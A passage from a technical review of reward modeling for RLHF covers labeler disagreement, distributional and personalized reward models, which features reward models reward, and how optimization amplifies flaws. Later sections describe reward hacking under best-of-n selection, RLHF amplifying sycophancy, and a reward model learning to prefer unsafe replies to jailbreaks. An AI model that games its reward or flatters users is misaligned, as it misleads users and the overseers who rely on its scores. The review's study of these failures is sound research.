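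Much of the models' accuracy also came from their starting point, an existing reward model that predicted 59.5% of PRISM participants' choices without having trained on their labels. Training on PRISM raised accuracy to about 64%, so the starting model already had roughly two thirds of the final advantage over random guessing.

A model could average 64% accuracy and still predict some people's choices badly. Cai and colleagues looked at the 10% of PRISM users with the lowest accuracy and found that even their own personalized method predicted only 38% of these users' choices, which is worse than random guessing. Chance alone can produce such a low figure, so it doesn't establish that a minority has opposite tastes. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for everybody and each person had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37%. Finding a real minority would take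 more labels from the same people.

### What labelers disagree about

Splitting labels by person does little to explain why labelers disagree. Most public preference datasets had only one label or a combined verdict per comparison, so Zhang and colleagues released the individual labels behind two of them. In MultiPref, four labelers judged each of about 10,000 comparisons and could call one reply slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 comparisons, three to five labelers scored each reply from 1 to 5. The original HelpSteer2 release excluded the comparisons with the most disagreement.

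Zhang and colleagues counted preferences as diverging if labelers favored opposite replies, unless all of them had only slight preferences or ties. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. The researchers then read samples of these comparisons and noted the apparent causes, of which one comparison can have several:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
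|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the chatbot can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |

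For example, one user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted to know what it meant. One reply brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other gave a simpler explanation. A labeler who knows some physics may well prefer the first reply, even though it would confuse a beginner.

The 39% alone does not show that labelers have different tastes. If four people agree about which reply is better but each clicks the wrong one 10% of the time, their labels will still differ on 34% of comparisons. Mistaken clicks are a less likely explanation when labelers significantly prefer opposite replies, as they did on 74 of the 500 MultiPref comparisons in the test set. The table supports the idea that most disagreements involve taste or interpretation, but it relies on the researchers' reading of the replies. Nobody asked the labelers for their reasons, and the researchers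 agreed only moderately about the causes (kappas just under 0.6).

### Majority labels or every label

Developers who have several labels per comparison can train on the majority label or use every label as a separate training example. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured how strongly each resulting reward model favored one reply over the other. For Bradley-Terry models, the figures are the average probability the model gives to the reply it scores higher, so 0.5 would mean no preference. The regression models predict HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5, and their figures are the average difference between the two replies' predicted scores.

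| Test comparisons | MultiPref: number | Bradley-Terry, majority | Bradley-Terry, all labels | HelpSteer2: number | Bradley-Terry, majority | Bradley-Terry, all labels | Regression, majority | Regression, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers agree on a preference | 127 | 0.786 | 0.669 | 298 | 0.751 | 0.718 | 0.811 | 0.676 |
| Most labelers declare a tie | 141 | 0.663 | 0.580 | 117 | 0.673 | 0.631 | 0.412 | 0.340 |
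| Preferences diverge | 178 | 0.798 | 0.663 | 147 | 0.722 | 0.678 | 0.706 | 0.573 |
| Preferences diverge strongly | 74 | 0.820 | 0.690 | 69 | 0.731 | 0.694 | 0.834 | 0.692 |
| All comparisons | 500 | 0.762 | 0.647 | 576 | 0.725 | 0.688 | 0.683 | 0.565 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels favored one reply slightly more strongly when labelers were divided (0.798) than when they agreed (0.786), and even more strongly when labelers had strong and opposite preferences. On HelpSteer2, the models favored one reply slightly less strongly when labelers disagreed, but the regression models again had their largest score gaps where labelers strongly disagreed.

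Training on every label lowered all the figures without changing this pattern. On MultiPref, the figure fell to 0.669 for agreed comparisons and 0.663 for contested ones. The model learned how often labelers agree overall, but not which comparisons they disagree on. Its confidence did become more realistic on average. The majority-trained model gave its preferred reply a 76% chance but matched only 66% of individual labels, while the model trained on all labels gave its preferred reply a 65% chance and matched 65%.

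The Bradley-Terry formula does not require this result. A model that detected that the necklace question was contested could give its two replies nearly equal scores. All the models did have smaller gaps for ties than for agreed preferences, so they had learned to detect when two replies are about equally good. A contested pair probably differs from a tie in the features the model uses, because one reply is much longer or more technical than the other, and such features predict a clear winner in many other comparisons.

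Reward models trained on majority labels predicted individual labels about as accurately as those trained on all labels. Accuracy was 66.3% versus 64.8% on MultiPref and 68.3% versus 67.8% on HelpSteer2, differences that could easily be chance with about 500 test comparisons.

Developers' choice of which comparisons to keep may matter more. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the Reddit summaries. One had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one covered a range of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. The model trained on the full range was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the model trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the least accurate.

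The models also seemed to learn different ideas of a good summary. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The high-agreement model's scores correlated more strongly with ratings of factual consistency (Kendall's tau of 0.75) than with ratings of relevance, meaning the choice of important content (0.51). For the model trained on a range of agreement levels, the correlations were 0.35 for consistency and 0.74 for relevance. Perhaps labelers agree more easily that a summary is false than about what it should include. A developer who keeps only the comparisons that labelers agree on may therefore get cleaner labels, but for a narrower concept.

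Another option is to change how far apart the scores should be. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, used the loss

loss = −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) − m ),

where the margin m is 1 if a group is unanimous and 0 if it splits evenly. A unanimous comparison needs a lead one point larger than an evenly split one to reach the same loss, so training pushes its scores further apart. Existing datasets seldom have enough labels to calculate m, so Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model, Llama-3 70B, judge each comparison ten times.

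They tested the resulting model on 150 comparisons, for which three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each reply. The correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for requests with several acceptable answers, and stayed at about 0.80 for requests with a single correct answer. The model still learns one shared ranking, but the gaps between scores better reflect how divided people are. However, both the training margins and the test figures are guesses about other people's votes.

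### Scores with a spread

The methods so far give each reply one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose distributional preference learning appeared earlier for its theory, had the model predict a range of scores instead. In one version, each reply has a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, as if each judge's score came from a bell curve. The loss for a comparison is

loss = −log Φ( (μ winner − μ loser) / √(s winner² + s loser²) ),

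where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Another version divides the scale into levels and predicts the probability of each.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a spread of scores for each reply, using a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels that did not specify the criterion. Clear instructions for picking a lock are good under one criterion and bad under the other, so their score should have a wide spread. Ranking replies by the low end of the spread instead of the mean made the model less likely to favor harmful replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A wide spread indicates that the labels for a reply conflict, but the model does not give separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

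Zhang and colleagues kept the bell curves and made fuller use of the labels. Their model learns to predict how many labelers will choose each of the five possible answers. If A's score minus B's is above 1.5, the judge calls A significantly better, between 0.5 and 1.5 slightly better, and between −0.5 and 0.5 a tie, with the same cutoffs in reverse for B. Suppose A leads by 1 on average:

| Judge's answer | Spread of the lead 0.5 | Spread of the lead 3 |
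|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 16% | 43% |
| A slightly better | 68% | 13% |
| Tie | 16% | 13% |
| B slightly better | 0.1% | 11% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 20% |

An ordinary reward model could give both cases similar scores. Here the wide spread shows that a fifth of the judges would strongly prefer B. Training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted shares and the labelers' answers. The loss also takes into account that a judge who likes one of two similar replies will probably like the other.

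Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to test whether the models could detect contested comparisons. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen contested comparison as more doubtful than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For models that give each reply a single score, a smaller gap between the two replies' scores counted as more doubt.

| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
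|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, majority labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, all labels | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean and spread, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
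| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The method in the last row flags replies that some people would probably give a 1 and others a 5. The best distributional models improved on the Bradley-Terry models by about 0.16 AUROC on each dataset, which shows that the text contains clues about which comparisons divide people. But an AUROC of 0.615 or 0.648 means the model still ranks a contested and an uncontested comparison in the wrong order more than a third of the time. The mean-and-spread model trained with Zhang and colleagues' loss also kept its accuracy, while the one trained with Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss was much less accurate.

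A spread also measures only doubt. It can be wide because judges want different things, because the request is confusing, or because many labelers clicked carelessly on replies of that kind. Developers could use it to find comparisons that need more labels, but they would still have to ask people what the disagreement is about.

### Why a spread needs anchors

If labelers only say which reply is better, the data do not determine how wide the spreads are. Suppose 70% prefer the short necklace reply. A lead of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1 fits that share, and so does a lead of 5.2 with a combined spread of 10, because the formula uses only the ratio of lead to spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying all the means and standard deviations in the model by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged.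 Adding a constant to every mean also leaves the predictions unchanged.

The unknown scale can differ from topic to topic, which is worse than having one unknown scale for the whole dataset. Labelers compare replies to the same request, so they never compare a reply about necklaces with one about refried beans. A flexible model could therefore multiply all the necklace scores and spreads by ten and leave the bean ones alone without changing its predictions. Comparing the two spreads would then not show which topic divides people more.

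Fang and colleagues add two fixed points, which they call anchors. For each reply, they ask whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of judges put a reply above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. If only 69% put it above 0 and 50% still put it above 1, the mean is again 1 but the standard deviation is 2. In general, let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that have those shares below them. Then

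s = (high threshold − low threshold) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = low threshold + s × z₁.

Two shares determine two unknowns, and this works for each reply separately. (Zhang and colleagues' cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.5 do a similar job, since they fix how large a lead has to be before a labeler calls it significant.) Fang and colleagues train on vote shares from pairs of replies and on the anchor labels together, with the loss

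loss = preference loss + λ × anchor loss,

where λ sets how much weight the anchors get. They report better results than other reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two more datasets, and also when they used the scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several replies.

The proof assumes that the anchor labels reflect the same range of opinion as the comparisons. But preference datasets rarely include such labels, so Fang and colleagues made them by scoring each reply with another reward model or a language model and dividing the scores at two thresholds. If that scorer always gives the necklace list the same score, the labels for that reply contain no human disagreement. The model can learn how hard the scorer's labels are to predict from the text, which may or may not resemble how much people differ. Anchor labels from several people per reply would fit the theory better, but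 the model would still give only an average and a measure of disagreement for each reply, without describing the competing views.

### A separate adapter for each annotator

Models that try to learn the views themselves need to know who gave each label. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) used two datasets in which the same four annotators labeled every item and explained their answers. In one, the annotators decided whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. One annotator, for instance, thought "He's a bad lot" does not imply that he is dishonest, because bad people can be honest. In the other dataset, they rated how closely two sentences match in meaning. Neither dataset involves preferences between chatbot replies.

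The labels and explanations showed lasting differences between the annotators, but these were clear only across many answers. A classifier identified the right annotator 57% of the time from one answer, with the influence of the item's content reduced, compared with 25% by guessing. Averaging answers to different items makes the annotator easier to identify because a single answer mostly reflects the item. The classifier was right 96% of the time when given the average of 50 answers from the same annotator.

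Chen and colleagues then trained an adapter for each annotator. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters added to a shared language model, and each one learned only from its own annotator's labels and explanations. In a further stage of training, they contrasted that annotator's answer to an item with another annotator's answer to the same item:

loss = −log σ( β × (gain for own answer − gain for other's answer) ).

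The gain is how much this stage has raised the log-probability of an answer, and β sets the strength of the contrast. Under this loss, the other answer counts as less typical of this annotator, but not necessarily as wrong.

For the smaller of the two Qwen models they tried, the results on whether a statement follows were:

| Method | Matches the annotator's label | A language model judge picks the right annotator out of four |
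|---|---|---|
| Only the annotator's ID in the prompt | 47% | 24% |
| ID, 50 past answers and a written profile | 55% | 28% |
| Separate adapter | 64% | 30% |
| Separate adapter plus contrast | 63% | 33% |

The adapters predicted labels much better than prompting did. Some of that gain may come from learning how people in general answer these questions. Testing each adapter on the other three annotators' labels would show how much of the gain is specific to one person. The contrast stage made the answers a little more recognizable but didn't improve label prediction. In this dataset it compared only answers with the same label, so it mainly taught the model how each person explains things.

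Chen and colleagues also tried one shared adapter that received the annotator's ID with each item. It was trained on everyone's answers but distinguished the annotators much less well than separate adapters did. This is consistent with Geva and colleagues' modest gains of two to four points from annotator IDs. An ID is a small part of the input, and the model can predict most answers fairly well without using it. Adding labeler IDs to preference data therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to tell the labelers apart.

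Of the methods here, separate adapters come closest to recovering a separate concept for each annotator. However, they would reproduce an annotator's misunderstanding of the task as faithfully as a considered view, and they needed hundreds of answers per person.

### When each person gives few labels

Preference datasets usually contain far fewer comparisons per user. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) selected users with at least five comparisons from two large datasets. The median user had 7 comparisons in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, and 22 in PRISM.

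With only seven comparisons per person, taste is hard to tell apart from chance. Someone who doesn't care about length will still pick the shorter reply at least five times out of seven 23% of the time. With 22 comparisons, a similar proportion (16 or more) comes up by chance only about 3% of the time. But that figure is for one feature, and tastes can also differ in format, tone and technical level, each of which is another chance for a false pattern. A model fitted separately to each person will therefore pick up a good deal of chance variation along with real taste.

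Personalized models try to get around this by sharing information between people. Bose and colleagues train a few scoring functions on everyone's labels and give each person a private set of weights:

score for person i = w₁ᵢ × R₁(x, reply) + w₂ᵢ × R₂(x, reply) + …

One method scores each response as a weighted sum of shared reward functions, with separate weights for each user, and learns the functions and weights together using the Bradley-Terry loss. For a new user, only the weights need to be learned. In a test on simulated users with very diverse tastes and 45 training examples each, the method predicted 94.3% of choices correctly, compared with 86.3% for a single model trained on everyone's pooled data. But the simulation built each user's taste as a weighted sum of existing reward models' scores, which matches the method's own assumption about how preferences are structured.

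Real labelers have been harder to personalize for. Bose and colleagues reported that a personalized method scored 71.0% on PRISM, against 62.5% for pooling. When Cai and colleagues ran the same method, it scored 63.0% and pooling scored 64.4%. Most of the other personalized methods they tried also failed to beat pooling on PRISM. Cai and colleagues' own method, which learns starting weights that it can adjust after a few examples, scored 65.3%. On the Reddit summaries, where each worker supplied more labels, it scored 69.6% or 69.7%, against about 68% for pooling. A gain of one or two points is small for the added complexity, though it might grow with more labels per person.

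Statisticians have a standard compromise called partial pooling, which moves each person's estimate toward the group average and moves it further when the person has given fewer labels. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied it to PRISM participants' ratings on a 100-point scale. A pooled reward model scores every reply, and a personal formula converts that score into the rating this person would give. The formula has a slope, for people who stretch or compress the scale, and an offset, for people who rate everything high or low. The weight on a person's own estimate is

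weight = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance of this person's estimate).

Suppose the average slope is 6, true slopes vary between people with a variance of 4, and the slope estimated from one person's ratings is 12. If that estimate has an error variance of 16, its weight is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, and the compromise is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2. With many more ratings, the error variance might fall to 1, which would raise the weight to 0.8 and the compromise to 10.8.

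One formula for everybody gave a typical error of 25.5 points on ratings held back for testing. A separate formula for each person lowered it to 23.7, and partial pooling lowered it to 23.3. Even crude personal estimates helped here because each person's formula has only two numbers to estimate, a slope and an offset. But these describe how people use the scale, not what they value. A formula with a positive slope leaves the replies in the same order, and Raj found that the model predicted 68.3% of choices correctly with or without the personal slopes.

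Raj tested age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency. Only gender was reliably linked to the personal formulas, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets, so grouping people by demographics would not have replaced personal data.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that removing the labelers who disagreed most did not improve the pooled data. Dropping low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, even though those labels were less useful than confident ones. Both results make sense if most departures from the majority are independent of one another, as the project's voting figures suggest.

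Pooling is therefore a sensible default for data with few labels per person, and on current evidence it predicts an unfamiliar labeler's choices about as well as a familiar one's. The pooled model still learns a compromise, close to a Borda count, among whoever happened to label. Keeping an anonymous ID with each label takes little effort and would let developers test on unseen labelers or fit personal models later. Collecting many labels for each of a few hundred comparisons would also help, because it would show which requests people disagree about before their labels are combined into a single score that hides the disagreement.

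## Inspecting trained reward models: which features they reward

Testing a reward model on new labelers measures how often it predicts their choices, but not which features of a reply it rewards. To find out, researchers have labeled the features of many replies and calculated how much each one adds to the score. They have also rescored replies after changing one feature, and trained reward models on the same labels from different starting points. Each method needs a comparison, either with people's choices or with another model trained on the same labels, to distinguish an artifact from a preference that judges hold.

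### Adding up the features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The earlier one had learned from three other datasets, and the later one had also learned from Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text as having or lacking 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the targets, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoilers" that a model might learn by accident. Revel and colleagues then fitted

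score = baseline for the prompt + β₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × feature 2 + … + error,

where a feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. They call β the feature's imprint. It is the number of points the feature adds if the other listed features stay the same. Training on Anthropic's data raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The later model's scores run from −8.5 to 6.2, so harmlessness is worth about a seventh of the whole range.

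One could test whether the remaining 0.81 for eloquence is an artifact by running the same regression on the labelers' choices. If labelers choose eloquent replies no more often than plain ones with the same other features, the model has learned something they don't care about. The answer still depends on which features are listed. If eloquent replies tend to be more accurate and accuracy isn't on the list, the regression attributes the effect of accuracy to eloquence. The formula also assumes that the effects of features add up, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that length, toxicity and similar features had weak effects individually and mattered more in combination.

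Revel and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the higher score to the reply the labeler had rejected, which they call alignment resistance. This rate fell from 43% to 26% with training on Anthropic's data.

| Which model matches the labeler's choice | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 48% | 86% |
| Only the later model | 26% | 74% |
| Only the earlier model | 8% | 47% |
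| Neither | 18% | 34% |

The last column must leave out the 73% of pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo's labels favored neither reply. On the rest, GPT-4 Turbo mostly agreed with the reward models where they both contradicted the labeler. Some of the contradicted labels are probably slips, which a good reward model should not reproduce. But the judgments of GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models may also reflect a shared standard of helpfulness that the labelers did not use. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own requests, so a worker may well be right about which reply is more helpful even when two language models disagree.

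### What the labels themselves contain

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) ran the regression on people's choices without deciding on the features in advance. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences, which is a small neural network that describes each pair using a few features from a limited set, here about four out of 32. A language model put each feature into words, and a logistic regression estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

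These features accounted for about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing. In one dataset, at least one of a pair's four features matched the labeler's written explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

Judges in different datasets preferred opposite kinds of replies. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a reply's win rate by 31 points, while in Anthropic's data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Reddit and Arena users liked flippant jokes, but Anthropic's crowdworkers did not. Merging such datasets can therefore create hidden context.

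The dislike of refusals in Arena's labels also appeared in a reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on them. They tested the model on the safety questions of a benchmark, RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25% right. It got 8.9%, which is so far below chance that it means the model had learned to prefer unsafe replies. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons that most strongly showed the dislike of refusals, a new model got 46.2%, and results on other subjects hardly changed. The dislike is not an artifact, because many Arena visitors evidently wanted their requests fulfilled and would say so, but a developer who wants a safe chatbot would consider it a pattern specific to those judges.

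Movva and colleagues also found that in the Community Alignment dataset, replies that emphasized environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, although 75% of the labelers placed themselves in the political center or on the left. When they read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Someone who asks for a weekend itinerary, for example, may reject a reply about eco-friendly hotels because it doesn't answer the question. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalize sustainability everywhere, even when users ask about it. Movva and colleagues did not test this, but it would be easy to check by adding relevant sustainability advice to replies and scoring them again.

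Community Alignment also records who gave each label, which makes it possible to estimate how much each feature's effect varied between people. The effect of lists varied most. Overall, paragraphs did much worse than bullet points, but an estimated 18% of labelers preferred paragraphs. A model that gives each reply a single score will learn to favor lists, even for the labelers who prefer paragraphs.

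### Changing one feature and scoring again

Eloquence and accuracy occur together in natural text, but editing a reply can change one without the other. Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1% of their pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the labelers fell by three percentage points, to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only sentiment had a significant effect. When the rewriting made the preferred reply less positive, the odds that the model switched to the wrong reply rose by 13%. Making the rejected reply more positive had a similar effect.

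That experiment assumed that people's preferences would stay the same after the rewriting. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had people judge the edited replies too. They used 100 questions for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. For example, the jargon version of an answer about the benefits of exercise mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis". Because rewriting itself changes a reply in other ways, they had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models trained on the Skywork preference dataset.

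Averaged across the features, the models' choices conflicted with the majority of the three people on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 15% for lists. The models chose the list about as often as people did, so the preference for lists is mostly one that judges share.

For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering reply about as often as people did but conflicted with them on 40.6% of pairs, so similar overall rates don't show that models and people agree on individual pairs. Two judges who each pick the flattering reply half the time, for unrelated reasons, will disagree on half the pairs. All these conflict rates may be somewhat too high because people could declare a tie, and the paper's formula counts a pair without a majority for the edited reply as a vote against it.

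The judges in this experiment had not labeled the training data, so where the models disagreed with them, the models could have been reflecting the original labelers' tastes. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one reply used lists, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The models may have learned a slight preference for jargon from the labels and exaggerated it. Vagueness is harder to explain that way and is the best candidate for an artifact among the five features, because its correlation with people's choices was about the same in the training data as among the new judges.

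Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to train the features out. They took comparisons in which neither reply had a given feature, added it to the rejected reply, and trained the models further on these altered comparisons. Conflict with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. This training is also a useful test of a feature, because removing it should reduce conflict with people if it is an artifact and increase conflict if people like it.

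### The same labels from different starting points

Some of a reward model's preferences may come from the language model it started as. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for these by asking "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scoring every entry in a model's vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work, some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

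The pattern held for whole categories of words across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, such as "success" and "capability", while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher, such as "friends" and "love". The base language models differed in the same way before preference training, judging by the probabilities they gave to each word.

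Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. On 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the two models narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With other data, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed the gap. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many comparisons.

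Since the labels were the same, labelers' tastes cannot explain the difference, so at least one model has learned something that did not come from the judges. The method can't show which one, and it would miss any bias that Llama and Gemma share. One-word answers are also an unusual test. Few labelers ever compared "Love" with "Freedom", so the labels contained little that could override the models' starting points.

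The result does suggest what happens where labels conflict. For a single comparison, the pull of the Bradley-Terry loss on the lead d of one reply over another is

pull = σ(d) − share of labels that favor the leader.

Suppose a reward model starts out scoring "Freedom" one point above "Love", which means it predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will prefer "Freedom". The strength of the training pull toward "Love" is the gap between that prediction and the share of labelers who actually prefer "Freedom". If every labeler prefers "Love", the pull is 0.73 − 0 = 0.73. If labelers split evenly, it is 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23, less than a third as strong. With unlimited training, an even split would still shrink the lead to zero. But developers usually make only one or two passes through the data, so more of the inherited lead should remain on questions that divide people than on questions where they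 agree against it. Christian and colleagues did not vary the amount of disagreement, so this remains a prediction.

### Why maximizing a score is different from comparing systems

A small bias matters little when someone uses a reward model to compare finished chatbots, because averaging over many replies protects the ranking, as it does with search systems. Suppose the model's score is a reply's quality plus 0.3 times an unrelated feature, such as padding, and that quality and padding are independent standard normal variables. The score then correlates at 0.96 with quality and puts 91% of random pairs of replies in the right order. If two chatbots each answer 1,000 requests, and neither pads more than the other, padding typically shifts the difference between their average scores by only 0.013.

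If the chatbot writes 1,000 replies to one request and keeps the one with the highest score, the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.044 = 3.38, because the largest of 1,000 standard normal values averages 3.24 and the score's standard deviation is √(1 + 0.3²) = 1.044. On average, the selected reply is 3.38 / 1.09 = 3.1 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 0.3 × 3.38 / 1.09 = 0.9 above it in the feature, so it is much better than a typical reply but also noticeably padded. The padding doesn't average out over more requests, because selection favors it every time.

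This is still a good bargain, since choosing by true quality would have given 3.24. But quality often has an upper limit. Once a reply has correctly said when the Vienna State Opera house was completed, it can't become more correct. Suppose no reply can have a quality above 1:

| | Best of 1,000: quality | Best of 1,000: feature | Best of 1,000,000: quality | Best of 1,000,000: feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
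| No limit | 3.1 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Limit of 1 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

About 159 of the 1,000 replies reach the limit. They tie on quality, so the choice between them depends on padding, and searching further only adds more padding.

So far the padding has been harmless, but readers may dislike extremes. If a reply's real value is its quality minus 0.1 times the square of the feature, a random reply is worth −0.18 on average, the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 0.2, and the highest-scoring of a million about −1. Over ordinary replies, the score still has a correlation of 0.93 with real value, so a test on random comparisons would not reveal the problem.

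Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove, under some assumptions about the scores, that as the number of candidates grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the best number of candidates is at the peak, but finding that peak requires a measure of true quality other than the score.

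### From a split among labelers to a uniform habit

Developers usually train the chatbot instead of picking from thousands of replies. Standard RLHF aims for

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score),

where β sets how far training may move the chatbot from where it began. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this kind of analysis to trace sycophancy from labelers' choices to the chatbot's behavior. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes the result, the direction of the change depends on the covariance, among the original chatbot's replies, between endorsing the user's view and the score. To a first approximation, that comes down to whether endorsing replies score higher on average.

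Suppose a chatbot agrees with its users in 30% of replies, and 62% of labelers prefer agreement when nothing else differs. A reward model that learns this preference scores agreeing replies 0.5 higher. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.5β), so the share of agreeing replies rises to 41% if β is 1 and to 84% if β is 5. Although the reward model correctly represents the split among labelers, the chatbot trained with β = 5 mostly produces replies that the other 38% would not prefer. Training would amplify an artifact with the same reward advantage just as much.

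Training can also lead the chatbot to replies that were rare in the labeled data, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes in a review of the statistics. Labelers' choices don't directly bear on the scores of these replies, so inherited preferences and artifacts can influence those scores more.

Some reward model errors do more harm than others. The obvious danger is scoring a bad reply above the best one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes another, in which a bad reply scores above the chatbot's current average but below the best reply. Training would still reach the best reply eventually, but it can first move the chatbot toward the bad one and stall there. A fixed test that only checked whether the best reply scored highest would count the reward model as correct.

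### Experiments with noisy labels

Random label errors modestly lower a reward model's scores on fixed comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 with half the labels randomized still scored 0.757 and 0.629 on its benchmarks, while models trained only on random labels scored 0.532 and 0.452. The majority rule predicts this, because a random label in a two-way comparison is right half the time, so about three quarters of all the labels are still correct.

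Results are worse when a model is optimized against such labels. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) used DPO to train Llama 3 to turn written priorities for health workers into formulas. The model's formulas beat those in the training data 55% of the time without added noise and 45% with a little noise. With noisy labels, the model tended to read ambiguous terms in unusual ways, based on accidental associations in the data.

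*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) added 15% label noise to the training data of small reward models and then trained chatbots against them. Every training method ended with lower true quality, measured by a separate "gold" score. In another experiment, people judged that the chatbot's replies had improved by step 79 of ordinary training but become much worse by step 158, while the reward model's score rose throughout.

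Real datasets are too small to average out every random error, and optimization favors the replies whose scores are most overestimated. These two effects are enough to explain the results without any labeler bias.

We can therefore learn little about real disagreement from experiments of this kind. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to swap the winner and loser in a fixed share of comparisons chosen at random. It presents this as a stand-in for labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory", but subjective labels depend on the content of the replies, unlike random swaps. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) similarly states that errors in preference data typically cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts. A better experiment would be to train one reward model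 on people who like lists and another on people who like paragraphs, optimize a chatbot against each, and have both groups judge the results.

### Models that follow the grader

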